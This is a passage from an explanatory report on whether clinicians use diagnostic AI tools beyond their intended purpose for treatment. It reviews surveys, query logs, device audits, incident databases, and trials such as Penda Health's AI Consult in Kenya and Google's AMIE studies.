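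The Korean psychiatrists in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* also used AI to compare medications. One thought that many physicians had probably used it to check drug interactions when they could not remember them. Another, who paid for ChatGPT and found it useful in outpatient practice, said that serious errors were "often noticeable". Some of this use has no official approval. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) also describes unapproved use by Swedish physicians.

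These accounts don't follow a single patient from a diagnosis to a dose in one conversation. That probably happens sometimes, since the same doctors ask the same tools both kinds of question, but this is an inference. Unlike the WHO app, ChatGPT has no validated diagnostic task. A doctor who asks it for a diagnosis is already relying on something untested, and asking for a dose extends that reliance.

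### Agents that continue after the diagnosis

An agent is software that works towards a goal by planning and carrying out steps, such as searching a patient's records or running a calculation. A chatbot normally waits for the doctor's next question, but an agent could move on to treatment and monitoring as part of its original task.

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe what this might look like. In one scenario, an agent assesses a 72-year-old with chest pain. It lists the possible causes, checks recent scans and blood tests, and points out which results are missing. In another, the patient has a newly diagnosed irregular heartbeat, and the agent weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding and ranks the anticoagulants, which are drugs that prevent clots. A third agent monitors a patient on warfarin, one of these drugs. It tracks the patient's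 clotting tests, looks for explanations for changes, such as missed doses or a new medicine, and alerts a clinician if the results leave the target range.

In these scenarios, a clinician approves any treatment or change of dose. Dinc and Ardic present them as illustrations rather than systems in clinical use, so the scenarios are evidence of what designers have in mind, not of scope creep that has already happened.

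If developers tested an agent on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring, using it for all three would not be scope creep, but the tests would have to cover the whole sequence. Dinc and Ardic point out that current benchmarks mostly score isolated predictions on fixed datasets. An agent could make the right diagnosis and still fail to order the confirmatory test or tell the clinician. An agent that stores a patient's history for months can detect slow changes, but it may also let a wrong diagnosis from the first day affect every later decision.

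Dinc and Ardic suggest giving an agent narrow limits at first and widening them gradually, through formal validation, as it proves reliable. That would be planned extension, whereas it would be scope creep if a hospital widened the limits only because nothing had gone wrong so far.

### Makers and buyers who want more functions

The WHO app has grown in stages. It started as a digital version of a training guide. In WHO's launch announcement, *Neglected tropical diseases of the skin*, an official invited people to use the app in workshops. The announcement added that health workers would find it useful in daily practice. Pons and colleagues report that the app later incorporated a second decision support tool, from the organisation No Leprosy Remains. WHO then added the two image models in 2023, according to *Potential of the World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App*.

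Users also wanted the app to do more. *Evaluating the World Health Organization's SkinNTDs App as a Training Tool* reports on 60 health workers in Ghana and Kenya who tried an earlier version between December 2022 and April 2023. All but one wanted it to store patient records. In the interviews, one person asked for management advice suited to different levels of care, and of the six who answered a question about whether the app could become a medical device, five thought it could.

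In this case, WHO's text on treatment was in the app before the AI models that diagnose from images. WHO's *Global Initiative on Artificial Intelligence for Skin Conditions* describes the whole app as a tool for "diagnosing and managing" skin NTDs, so a health worker who looks up a treatment in it is using it as WHO intended. The accuracy tests do not show whether patients do well when a health worker goes from the AI's answer to the treatment page. A maker can create an untested use like this either by adding a diagnostic function to an existing guide or by adding treatment to a diagnostic tool. Commercial products may expand in similar ways, as with the note-taking and health-coaching products discussed at the MHRA's workshop.

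Hospitals that buy narrow tools may also want them to do more. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) is a study of Veye Lung Nodules, software that finds, classifies and measures small growths in the lungs on CT scans. It draws on interviews in 2022 with 39 people, including radiologists, hospital IT staff and patients. Senior managers knew how much it cost to buy, validate and install a separate AI product for a single diagnostic task, and looked for AI with broader uses in lung cancer or lung disease. A trainee radiologist wanted the software to track a nodule's volume across many scans, since at the time it compared only the latest two.

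The software's measurements already influenced patients' follow-up. A radiographer said that radiologists who don't measure volume often recommend unnecessary follow-up, so having the volume could spare patients a referral. But a chest radiologist worried that less experienced colleagues would send patients for unnecessary repeat scans because the software had flagged their nodules. Neither effect is scope creep in itself, because measuring and monitoring nodules is part of what the product is for.

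The interviews show demand for broader tools, but they don't show that anyone used this one beyond its purpose. Farič and colleagues still list the extension of scope as one of the distinct issues for this kind of AI. They also doubt that the careful scrutiny they saw would last as the technology spread to other fields of medicine. Hospitals have a financial reason to extend a tool's scope, because each extra use makes an expensive installation easier to justify. A new use of software they already own may also seem almost free if nobody counts the cost of validating it.

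### Work that moves to less specialised staff

In Kenya, the shortage of dermatologists made the app attractive and left few specialists to check the treatment that followed. Such shortages can result in a diagnostic tool guiding treatment even if the software never changes.

However, a shortage of trained X-ray readers need not lead straight to treatment based on software output. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes software that can help in such settings by reading chest X-rays and picking out people who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The decision to treat can then wait for the test result. But confirmatory testing is often limited too. If the laboratory is far away or has a long backlog, staff may be tempted to treat based on the X-ray result alone, though this risk is plausible rather than documented.

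Richer health systems also hope to spread specialist work more widely. One consultant told Farič and colleagues that AI would allow people with less specialist knowledge to reach the same answers as experts. But the experts in that study had learned where the software tended to miss growths, for example inside the central airways and near the large blood vessels in the middle of the chest, and they checked those areas themselves. Less experienced staff using the same software would not automatically have that knowledge.

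### Complications

None of these studies documents a health worker using a diagnostic tool to handle a complication. Leprosy seems a likely source of such a case because its complications often show on the skin. *Hansen's Disease* (another name for leprosy) explains that patients can have immune reactions before, during or after treatment. In the first of the two main types, existing patches become inflamed, new ones appear, and inflamed nerves can affect feeling and movement. *Artificial intelligence in assisting pathogenic microorganism diagnosis and treatment* calls leprosy reactions a major cause of permanent nerve damage.

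The red, sore patch in the nurse's third week could be a reaction of this kind, and a second answer of "leprosy" would not warn her about the danger to the man's nerves.

*On the usage of artificial intelligence in leprosy care*, a systematic review, found that most studies use images to help with diagnosis, and only a few deal with treatment or later monitoring. One system predicts the risk of a leprosy reaction from clinical, demographic and genetic data, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 86%. Its developers built it for that purpose, so it is not an example of scope creep.

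The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such use is rare. A health worker who mistook a leprosy reaction for a worsening infection might never learn of the mistake, and so would not report it in an interview. We also can't generalize from leprosy to drug reactions or diabetic wounds, where clinicians may well be using diagnostic tools this way.

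## How common is use beyond the intended purpose?

Nobody appears to have measured directly how often clinicians use diagnostic tools to manage patients. To measure this, researchers would have to pick a tool with a clearly stated diagnostic purpose, record every patient it was used on, and find out which treatment decisions then depended on its output. The Kenyan study of the WHO skin app comes closest, but it is based on interviews rather than counts.

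The indirect evidence comes from surveys, logs of clinicians' questions, audits of makers' intended-purpose statements, and incident reports. Many clinicians ask AI tools about treatment, in some settings more often than about diagnosis. But most of them use general-purpose LLMs or services that openly offer treatment advice, so the evidence can't show how often a tool meant only for diagnosis is used to guide treatment.

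### Surveys of clinicians

In three surveys, clinicians reported their own use of AI. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) covers the use of tools that the respondents' institution had not provided, at a medical school and hospital in Tucson, Arizona. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) covers general practitioners (GPs) in the UK. *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (Sengupta, Panda and colleagues, 2026) covers skin specialists across India. The table also includes the Swedish and Korean studies, which collected free-text answers.

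| Survey | Respondents | Response | Diagnosis and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pungitore and Mosier, May–June 2026 | 44 clinicians and medical students | About 2.2% of roughly 2,000 | Frequent "diagnostic assistance" and "clinical decision support" among those who did most clinical work |
| Blease and colleagues, January 2026 | 1,004 GPs | 11.88% of GPs who visited the host website opened the survey | Of 522 AI users, 28% used it for possible diagnoses and 27% for treatment options |
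| Sengupta and colleagues, June 2025–April 2026 | 377 dermatologists | About 8% (estimated) | Possible diagnoses among the main uses |
| *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, October–December 2025 | 408 psychiatrists, 311 with usable answers | Emails went to all members of the national association | Comparing medications, checking interactions |
| Petersson and colleagues, December 2023–January 2024 | 357 physicians who already used AI | About 64% of 557 | Mainly possible diagnoses; help with choosing treatment was a wish |

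Only the British survey has figures for both diagnosis and treatment. Among its respondents, 145 GPs used generative AI for possible diagnoses and 139 for treatment options (about one in seven for each). Respondents could tick several tasks, and Blease and colleagues received only the totals, so the number who did both could be anything from zero to 139. Even a GP who ticked both may have asked about one patient's diagnosis and another patient's treatment. Two-thirds of the users relied on ChatGPT, which is not a purely diagnostic tool.

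Of the 66 locums (doctors who fill in temporarily at different practices) who used AI, 47% used it for possible diagnoses and 36% for treatment options, compared with 21% for each among GP partners. Perhaps locums have fewer familiar colleagues to ask, though the survey doesn't test this.

Use of generative AI among British GPs has grown quickly. The previous year's survey, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 25% of 1,005 GPs used it, and by January 2026 the figure was 52%. (Blease and colleagues report a rise of 24 percentage points, but the two figures differ by 27.) Both surveys used convenience samples of GPs who chose to respond, so some of the change could reflect who took part.

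In the Tucson survey, 43 of the 44 respondents had used AI for work in the previous six months, but nearly 2,000 people didn't respond. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the nonrespondents had used AI, to almost 100%, if all of them had. It is presumably far above 2%, but the survey doesn't narrow the range much.

Whether an institution provided a tool is a separate question from whether a doctor uses it for its intended purpose. A doctor can use an unapproved reference tool exactly as its maker intended, or treat a hospital's approved triage software as a diagnostic test. The Tucson institutions provided only one AI tool, for clinical documentation, so almost any other use counted as non-institutional. The survey also listed "diagnostic assistance" and "clinical decision support" as separate tasks, but the second can include the first, so even exact counts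 for the two would not have separated diagnosis from treatment.

The Indian survey is more useful as evidence of demand. Before asking about AI, Sengupta and colleagues asked dermatologists what they found difficult in their work. More named treatment planning in difficult cases (57.0%) than diagnostic uncertainty (48.0%). However, about 75% of those who struggled with treatment were satisfied with their current methods, most often reading guidelines, compared with 69% of those who struggled with diagnosis. So many dermatologists want help with treatment, but existing sources already provide some of it. About half of the dermatologists used AI, mostly general LLMs. One of their main uses was summarising research, which can easily include research on how to treat a particular patient.

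The Swedish answers are only weak evidence that doctors rarely asked AI about treatment. One physician wanted help choosing between treatments when many variables mattered, and several wanted to analyse patients over time, which none of them reported having done. But Petersson and colleagues had not set out to study unapproved tools. Respondents mentioned them when answering broader questions, such as how AI had changed their work, so a doctor who checked doses with ChatGPT had no particular reason to mention it. The answers are also nearly three years old.

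The Korean psychiatrists' answers, from late 2025, include questions about medication, but they can't establish a trend because the country, the specialty and the survey questions were all different. The psychiatrists were asked to describe a memorable experience with generative AI, which favours unusual events over routine ones. Some described patients who requested drugs that a chatbot had recommended, a way for AI to influence treatment that a survey of clinicians' own use would miss.

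### Logs of clinicians' questions

Logs don't depend on what clinicians remember or are willing to admit. OpenEvidence, an LLM-based tool that answers health professionals' clinical questions, is probably the largest service of its kind. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), the company told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians used it, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026.

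In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) analysed 620 real questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. An LLM sorted the questions into eleven themes. The largest was "Therapeutics and Toxicity", followed by "Evaluation and Management" and then "Diagnosis and Prognosis". This ranking suggests that treatment is a major use of the service, but it doesn't measure how often physicians ask about treatment. The researchers filtered a sample of 3,600 questions drawn across 36 specialties, and the final set included only those that a physician had rated for the study.

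Clinicians also asked about treatment more often than diagnosis on MedArena, a website where they submit a question and choose between answers from two LLMs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified questions that 357 clinicians had submitted up to November 2025. About a third were about treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were about cases and diagnosis. Most of the rest were requests for medical facts or evidence. But people visit MedArena to compare models, so some of their questions may have been tests rather than requests for help with a patient.

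About 20% of MedArena conversations went beyond a single question. These conversations could show clinicians moving from diagnosis to treatment, but Wu and colleagues gave each query one category and didn't track changes in subject.

A small pilot of another clinical assistant comes slightly closer. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), participants filled in 90 diary entries and could select several uses in each. They selected treatment advice in 47 entries, disease details and differential diagnosis (working out which diseases could explain the symptoms) in 46, and medication details and diagnosis in 36 each. Since 47 and 46 add up to 93, at least three entries must have combined treatment advice with disease details or differential diagnosis. The overlap could be as high as 46, and an entry that combined them may have covered more than one patient.

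An older log shows a very different pattern of use. In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues classified 106,942 queries from 989 physicians, mostly in China, between August 2023 and April 2024. Only 12.25% concerned clinical practice and 0.94% medication, while 60.2% were for medical research, such as writing, translation and data analysis. The physicians used a website that offered free access to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, when most of them had few other ways to reach such models. Nearly half of the physicians were under 25. Clinical questions made up 26.4% of queries from mobile phones but 10.7% from computers, perhaps because people are more likely to have a phone with them when they see patients.

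The share of treatment questions therefore depends heavily on the service, its users and the period, and no single percentage would hold for clinicians in general. A high share isn't evidence of scope creep either. A review titled *OpenEvidence* lists treatment options, drug doses and interactions among that service's intended uses, so a doctor who asks the service about a dose is using it as its makers expect.

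The log of a tool that only names diseases would contain the photographs and the answers, but no record of the drug that the health worker then looked up elsewhere. To count cases of scope creep, researchers would have to link the log to the same patients' prescriptions and referrals, and then ask the health workers what they had based their decisions on.

### Audits of intended-purpose statements

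Even with all those records, researchers would still need to know the tool's intended purpose. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) examined the intended-purpose statements of 139 AI products for medical images. All 139 products had a CE mark, which is required for sale in the EU. They checked each statement for six items.

| Item | Statements that included it (of 139) |
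|---|---|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Disease or medical indication | 89 (64%) |
| Users | 81 (58%) |
| Patients | 29 (21%) |
| Setting | 24 (17%) |

Seven statements had all six items, and 78 had three or fewer. One of the weakest described its product as software for "prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities", without specifying a disease, body part, users, patients or setting.

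Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray tool 1,000 times in a year, including 200 times on children. If the maker's statement of intended purpose limits the tool to adults, an auditor can count 200 uses outside that purpose. If the statement doesn't specify which patients the tool is for, the auditor could count none, because nothing excludes children, or 200, by assuming the maker had only adults in mind. The hospital's records are the same in both cases, so better records wouldn't settle which count is right.

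A statement of intended purpose can also be too broad to show when use has moved from diagnosis into management. One product in the audit helps radiologists find small growths in the lungs, but its stated purpose also includes aiding "final diagnosis and patient management decisions". A doctor who plans treatment around its output is arguably still using it as intended.

Other statements are contradictory. Fifty-six of the 139 had disclaimers, and 13 of these conflicted with what the maker claimed for the product. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected abnormalities and marks where they are, yet its maker states that it is neither a diagnostic device nor an aid to planning a patient's management. Doctors would seem to have little reason to open such a list except to help with diagnosis or management. The share of use that an auditor counted as beyond the intended purpose could therefore range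 from almost none to almost all, depending on whether they followed the claim or the disclaimer.

These counts are based on statements that the makers supplied for a public website in 2022, and the documents they gave to regulators may be more complete. The makers of another 46 products didn't respond. Statements for products certified under the EU's newer device rules showed signs of improvement. In one middle risk class (IIa), 18 of 23 statements under the newer rules specified the users, compared with 27 of 55 under the old ones. But only 8 of those 23 specified the patients, and none of the nine statements in the next class up specified the setting.

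An auditor could avoid the problem by comparing each use with the studies that tested the tool, rather than with the maker's statement. That would measure scope creep rather than off-label use, but makers would have to publish whom they tested their tools on and for which decisions.

### Incident reports

Harm from use beyond a tool's purpose might also appear in reports to regulators. In the US, manufacturers, health professionals and patients can report problems with medical devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reported events involving 36 AI devices, or 5.2% of the devices it examined. The events were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

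These categories describe what went wrong rather than how the device was used, so the totals can't show what share of events involved use beyond the intended purpose. A malfunction may not even involve the AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA's list of AI devices includes implants and other hardware as well as software.

The other 95% of devices may also have caused problems, because incidents with medical devices can go unreported. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may not realise that a device played a part, may not know how to report the incident, or may work somewhere reporting is not customary. The first reason probably matters most for scope creep. If an app correctly identifies a disease and the patient then gets the wrong dose, the app has worked as intended,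 and the health worker is likely to see a prescribing error rather than a problem with a device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which studied the FDA's reports on AI devices, also says it is unclear how well the reporting system captures the kinds of problems these devices cause.

Problems with general-purpose chatbots are probably even less likely to appear in the database. It covers medical devices, and a doctor who gets a bad dose recommendation from ChatGPT may not think of the chatbot as a medical device.

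*Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of a device that seals punctured arteries, notes that MAUDE can't establish definitive rates of harm because it relies on clinicians to report events. Even complete reporting would give only a count of incidents, and calculating a rate also requires the number of times people used the device. For scope creep, that would be the number of times people used a tool beyond its purpose, including the times when nothing went wrong.

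## How good is AI advice on management when it is tested directly?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Kenya that directly tested whether AI advice to clinicians helps their patients, which counting how often clinicians ask AI about treatment can't show. The trial took place in 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi where clinical officers provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, an LLM-based tool inside the clinics' electronic record system. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 of their patients took part.

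Penda built AI Consult to comment on both diagnosis and treatment, so using it for treatment is not scope creep. The trial is still a useful comparison because it shows what evidence for management advice looks like and how hard it is to get.

### The Penda trial

AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record (without the patient's identity) to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The clinician then sees a green (no concern), yellow or red (critical concern) signal, and can ignore the advice. The tool mostly checks plans that clinicians have already made, whereas the nurse with the leprosy app asked for a plan she could not make herself.

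The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as an inappropriate prescription, a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

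Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

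The adjusted figure favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, treatment at clinic A fails for 40 of 1,000 patients (4%) with the tool and 20 of 400 (5%) without it. At clinic B, it fails for 2 of 400 (0.5%) with the tool and 10 of 1,000 (1%) without it. The failure rate is lower with the tool at both clinics, but the overall rate is 3.0% with it and 2.1% without it, because most of the patients treated with the tool were at clinic A, where failures are more common.

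Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but is consistent with either a small benefit or none. The trial is even less informative about rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the study, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

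### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote down. Experts rated the records of 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 71% higher for the treatment plan (confidence interval 25% to 134%) and 74% higher for the diagnosis (28% to 136%).

The trial's data on actual prescribing are less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the right treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with it and 24% without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance, since each group contained fewer than 200 patients. The ratings may have been more favorable because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, improving the record more than the care. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents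 the LLM cost.

An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when it compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. But when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and this difference was not statistically significant either. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so they had an interest in the result.

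The study's figures help explain how errors can fall while outcomes stay much the same. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians would have to use the tool in 13.9 visits to prevent a treatment error in one, which means about 72 fewer visits with an error per 1,000. If that is a 13% reduction, reviewers must have found treatment errors in roughly 550 of every 1,000 visits without the tool and 480 with it. Yet only about 43 in 1,000 patients said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors made no difference to whether patients soon felt better. Some errors were unlikely to affect this, because the reviewers also looked for omissions such as missing patient education or follow-up plans.

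Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. If one treatment error in 20 causes a treatment failure within 14 days, preventing 72 errors per 1,000 visits would prevent about four failures, close to the trial's best estimate of five. The trial was designed to detect ten, so on this assumption the tool could have noticeably improved clinicians' performance without the trial being able to confirm that patients benefited.

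The results are also compatible with no benefit, if most of the errors reviewers count don't matter. A drop in rated errors is still better evidence about management than diagnostic accuracy, because reviewers at least looked at the treatment.

The choice of reviewer also affects the result. In Korom and colleagues' study, visits with AI Consult had 13% fewer treatment errors when physicians graded them and 22% fewer when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model behind the tool and may share some of its biases. A benchmark that uses an LLM to grade treatment advice could therefore rate the advice higher than doctors would.

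### Harmful and missing advice

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review the advice in 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. About one red alert in 24 could therefore have caused harm if the clinician followed it.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232, so they must have followed at least part of it in most of the unjustified cases. Presumably they often left out something the experts considered important, which is another reason why good advice may have had little effect on patients.

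The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult failed to warn about something. If a clinician prescribed a dangerous dose and the signal stayed green, the case would not have been in the sample. The experts would also have had to review a random sample of green and yellow signals to measure these failures.

Clinicians who used an earlier version had noticed some errors themselves. That version responded only when a clinician pressed a button and chose a type of advice. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that 23% of 75,519 requests in 2024 were for a management plan. In interviews, clinicians mostly described the advice as accurate, but some said it included drugs that weren't available in Kenya. The tool's advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs sometimes differed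 from the Kenyan protocol. Four clinicians said the tool had misidentified medicines, and one said it had classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

Users' ratings would not have revealed these problems. Clinicians rated about 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team also found no unsafe advice when it audited 100 cases from the earlier version. The trial's experts judged a later version and looked only at red alerts, which may come from harder cases, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But the contrast suggests that a small internal audit is weak evidence that treatment advice is safe.

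Local practice matters in other fields too. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Watson's recommendations agreed with clinicians' decisions only 33% of the time in Denmark and 12% of the time for gastric cancer in China. Doctors in different countries can have good reasons to choose different treatments, so these figures don't show who was right. The low agreement does mean that a hospital can't assume treatment advice developed elsewhere will fit its own practice.

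### AMIE over several visits

Tests on written or acted cases are much easier to run than trials with patients. Goh and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of whether GPT-4 improves physicians' performance on patient care tasks. Agweyu and colleagues cite it among comparisons based on written cases, which suggest that LLMs can match or exceed clinicians on some tasks. But written cases don't measure patient outcomes, so a good score on them is compatible with the lack of a clear benefit at Penda.

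Google has tested AI management advice with actors playing patients who return for follow-up visits. Its research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) first held diagnostic conversations with simulated patients. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) extended it to treatment and follow-up in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, and tested it again on the new tasks. A planned extension should look much like this, although AMIE is not a product on sale.

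The new version has two parts. One talks with the patient and keeps a summary of earlier visits. The other plans the care: it searches 627 clinical guidelines, selects about six that seem relevant, drafts four plans and merges them into one that cites the guidelines. The conversational part then uses the plan in its replies.

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. An actor played the same patient twice, once by text chat with AMIE and once with a physician. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had made them. At the first visit, they considered 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the physicians' plans appropriate overall. At later visits, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. AMIE's advantage lasted longer in how precise its treatment recommendations were and how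 well they followed the guidelines.

| Share of treatment plans with a favourable rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently precise: AMIE | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Sufficiently precise: physicians | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| In line with guidelines: AMIE | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| In line with guidelines: physicians | 75% | 76% | 81% |

The comparison, published in *Nature* in June 2026, may have favoured AMIE. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains several objections. The guidelines were British, but the physicians worked in India and Canada and might have done better against the guidelines they normally use. One referee who read some of the conversations doubted that real doctors would behave as some of the physicians had. In a rheumatoid arthritis case, for example, the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. If the physicians performed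 unusually badly, matching or beating them is less of an achievement.

The same referee noted that AMIE's plan for a patient with a rare adrenal tumour did not appear to consider whether the patient was having a hypertensive crisis (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), or to include genetic testing after the diagnosis. Another referee questioned the statistics. The preprint describes the difference between 100% and 98% for appropriate follow-up recommendations as highly significant, but in 100 cases that is a difference of two cases, which could easily be chance.

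AMIE's knowledge of drugs was weaker than its ratings for treatment plans might suggest. A plan can look precise and follow the guidelines even when the system that wrote it makes many mistakes about drugs. Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE on 600 multiple-choice questions based on American and British drug references. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE's conversational part, drafted the questions, and pharmacists revised them. Even on the easier questions, and with the references available, AMIE answered only 73.8% correctly, compared with 67.4% for physicians. It also outperformed physicians on the harder questions. However, a referee worried that Gemini might favour questions it could answer itself.

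### From actors to patients

AMIE has since had conversations with real patients, but none of them received treatment based on its management plans. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited patients at a primary care clinic in Boston to chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took their medical history and gave them a list of possible diagnoses, which their physician or nurse practitioner could also see. If patients asked, it suggested next steps to discuss at the appointment. It also wrote a full management plan, but the researchers stored the plan without showing it to the patients or their clinicians.

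For 98 patients, the researchers could compare AMIE's stored plan with what the clinician had done. Experts rated both without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE was about as good as the clinicians at listing diagnoses but worse at parts of management, even though it had interviewed the same patients for both.

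The researchers adapted a version of AMIE for a single conversation before an appointment, rather than using the multi-visit system from the simulations. The study is also weak evidence about safety, because a plan can't harm anyone if nobody follows it, and 98 patients would be too few to reveal rare harms anyway. A physician watched every conversation by video and never had to stop one, although supervisors clarified a few points and corrected an error about the date of an operation.

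Google Research announced a larger test, a randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Schaekermann (2026) says in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* that Google has launched the study. No results appear to be public yet. Whether the study can show that management advice works will depend on what the clinicians do with the advice and how long the researchers follow the patients.

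### Complications and long-term follow-up

None of these studies followed patients long enough to evaluate treatment for a chronic disease. The Penda trial followed patients for 14 days and recorded whether those with high blood pressure or diabetes started treatment, but not whether their blood pressure or blood sugar came under control. A small improvement in prescribing could prevent strokes years later without preventing any treatment failures in the first two weeks, and an unsuitable drug might cause no obvious trouble until long after the final follow-up call.

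In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues looked at patients' records again after eight weeks to establish the final diagnosis. They did not use the records to assess how patients fared under their actual treatment, and they could not have learned how the same patients would have fared under AMIE's plans.

AMIE's simulations come closest to follow-up care, since the actors returned with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. The conversations were usually about two days apart, but everyone acted as if the scripted interval, such as two weeks, had passed. As the visits went on, specialists and actors became less likely to call a tie between AMIE and the physicians on how well they monitored and adjusted their plans. Across all the qualities rated, they typically preferred AMIE in 42% of cases and the physician in 8%, with no clear preference in the rest.

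But the scenarios specified each patient's progress in advance. If AMIE had recommended too high a dose at the first visit, the actor would presumably still have returned with the scripted symptoms. The simulation can therefore show whether AMIE responds sensibly to new information, but not whether its mistakes build up over a course of treatment. A trial with real patients over several months could test both.

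There is even less evidence on complications. The Penda trial counted some of them as treatment failures, but it had no separate outcome for how well clinicians handled complications with or without the tool. The nurse's patient developed a red, sore patch three weeks after starting treatment, a week after the Penda researchers would have made their last follow-up call. Even if the nurse's app had gone through a similar trial, the trial would have provided no direct evidence on whether to stop the drugs.

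### Cleared devices with outcome trials

Penda's trial is unusual because it measured patients' outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and found registered trials linked to only 34 of them (2.5%). For three devices (0.2%), the trial's main outcome was one that directly matters to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Another 28 trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or other indirect outcomes, and the remaining three measured processes, such as how efficiently staff worked.

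Only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment guidance, while twenty concerned diagnosis and seven concerned screening. This partly reflects what the devices are for, since 78% of them belong to radiology and many only analyse images. A device that measures a tumour but gives no treatment advice may not need a trial of such advice. But a hospital that wants to base treatment on the device's output will usually find no registered outcome trial to support that use.

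The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably somewhat higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched for publications automatically, so they could have missed studies that used a different product name or were registered elsewhere. But even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the total would be only about 30 devices, or roughly 2%.

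## Can users without specialist training tell when advice is out of scope?

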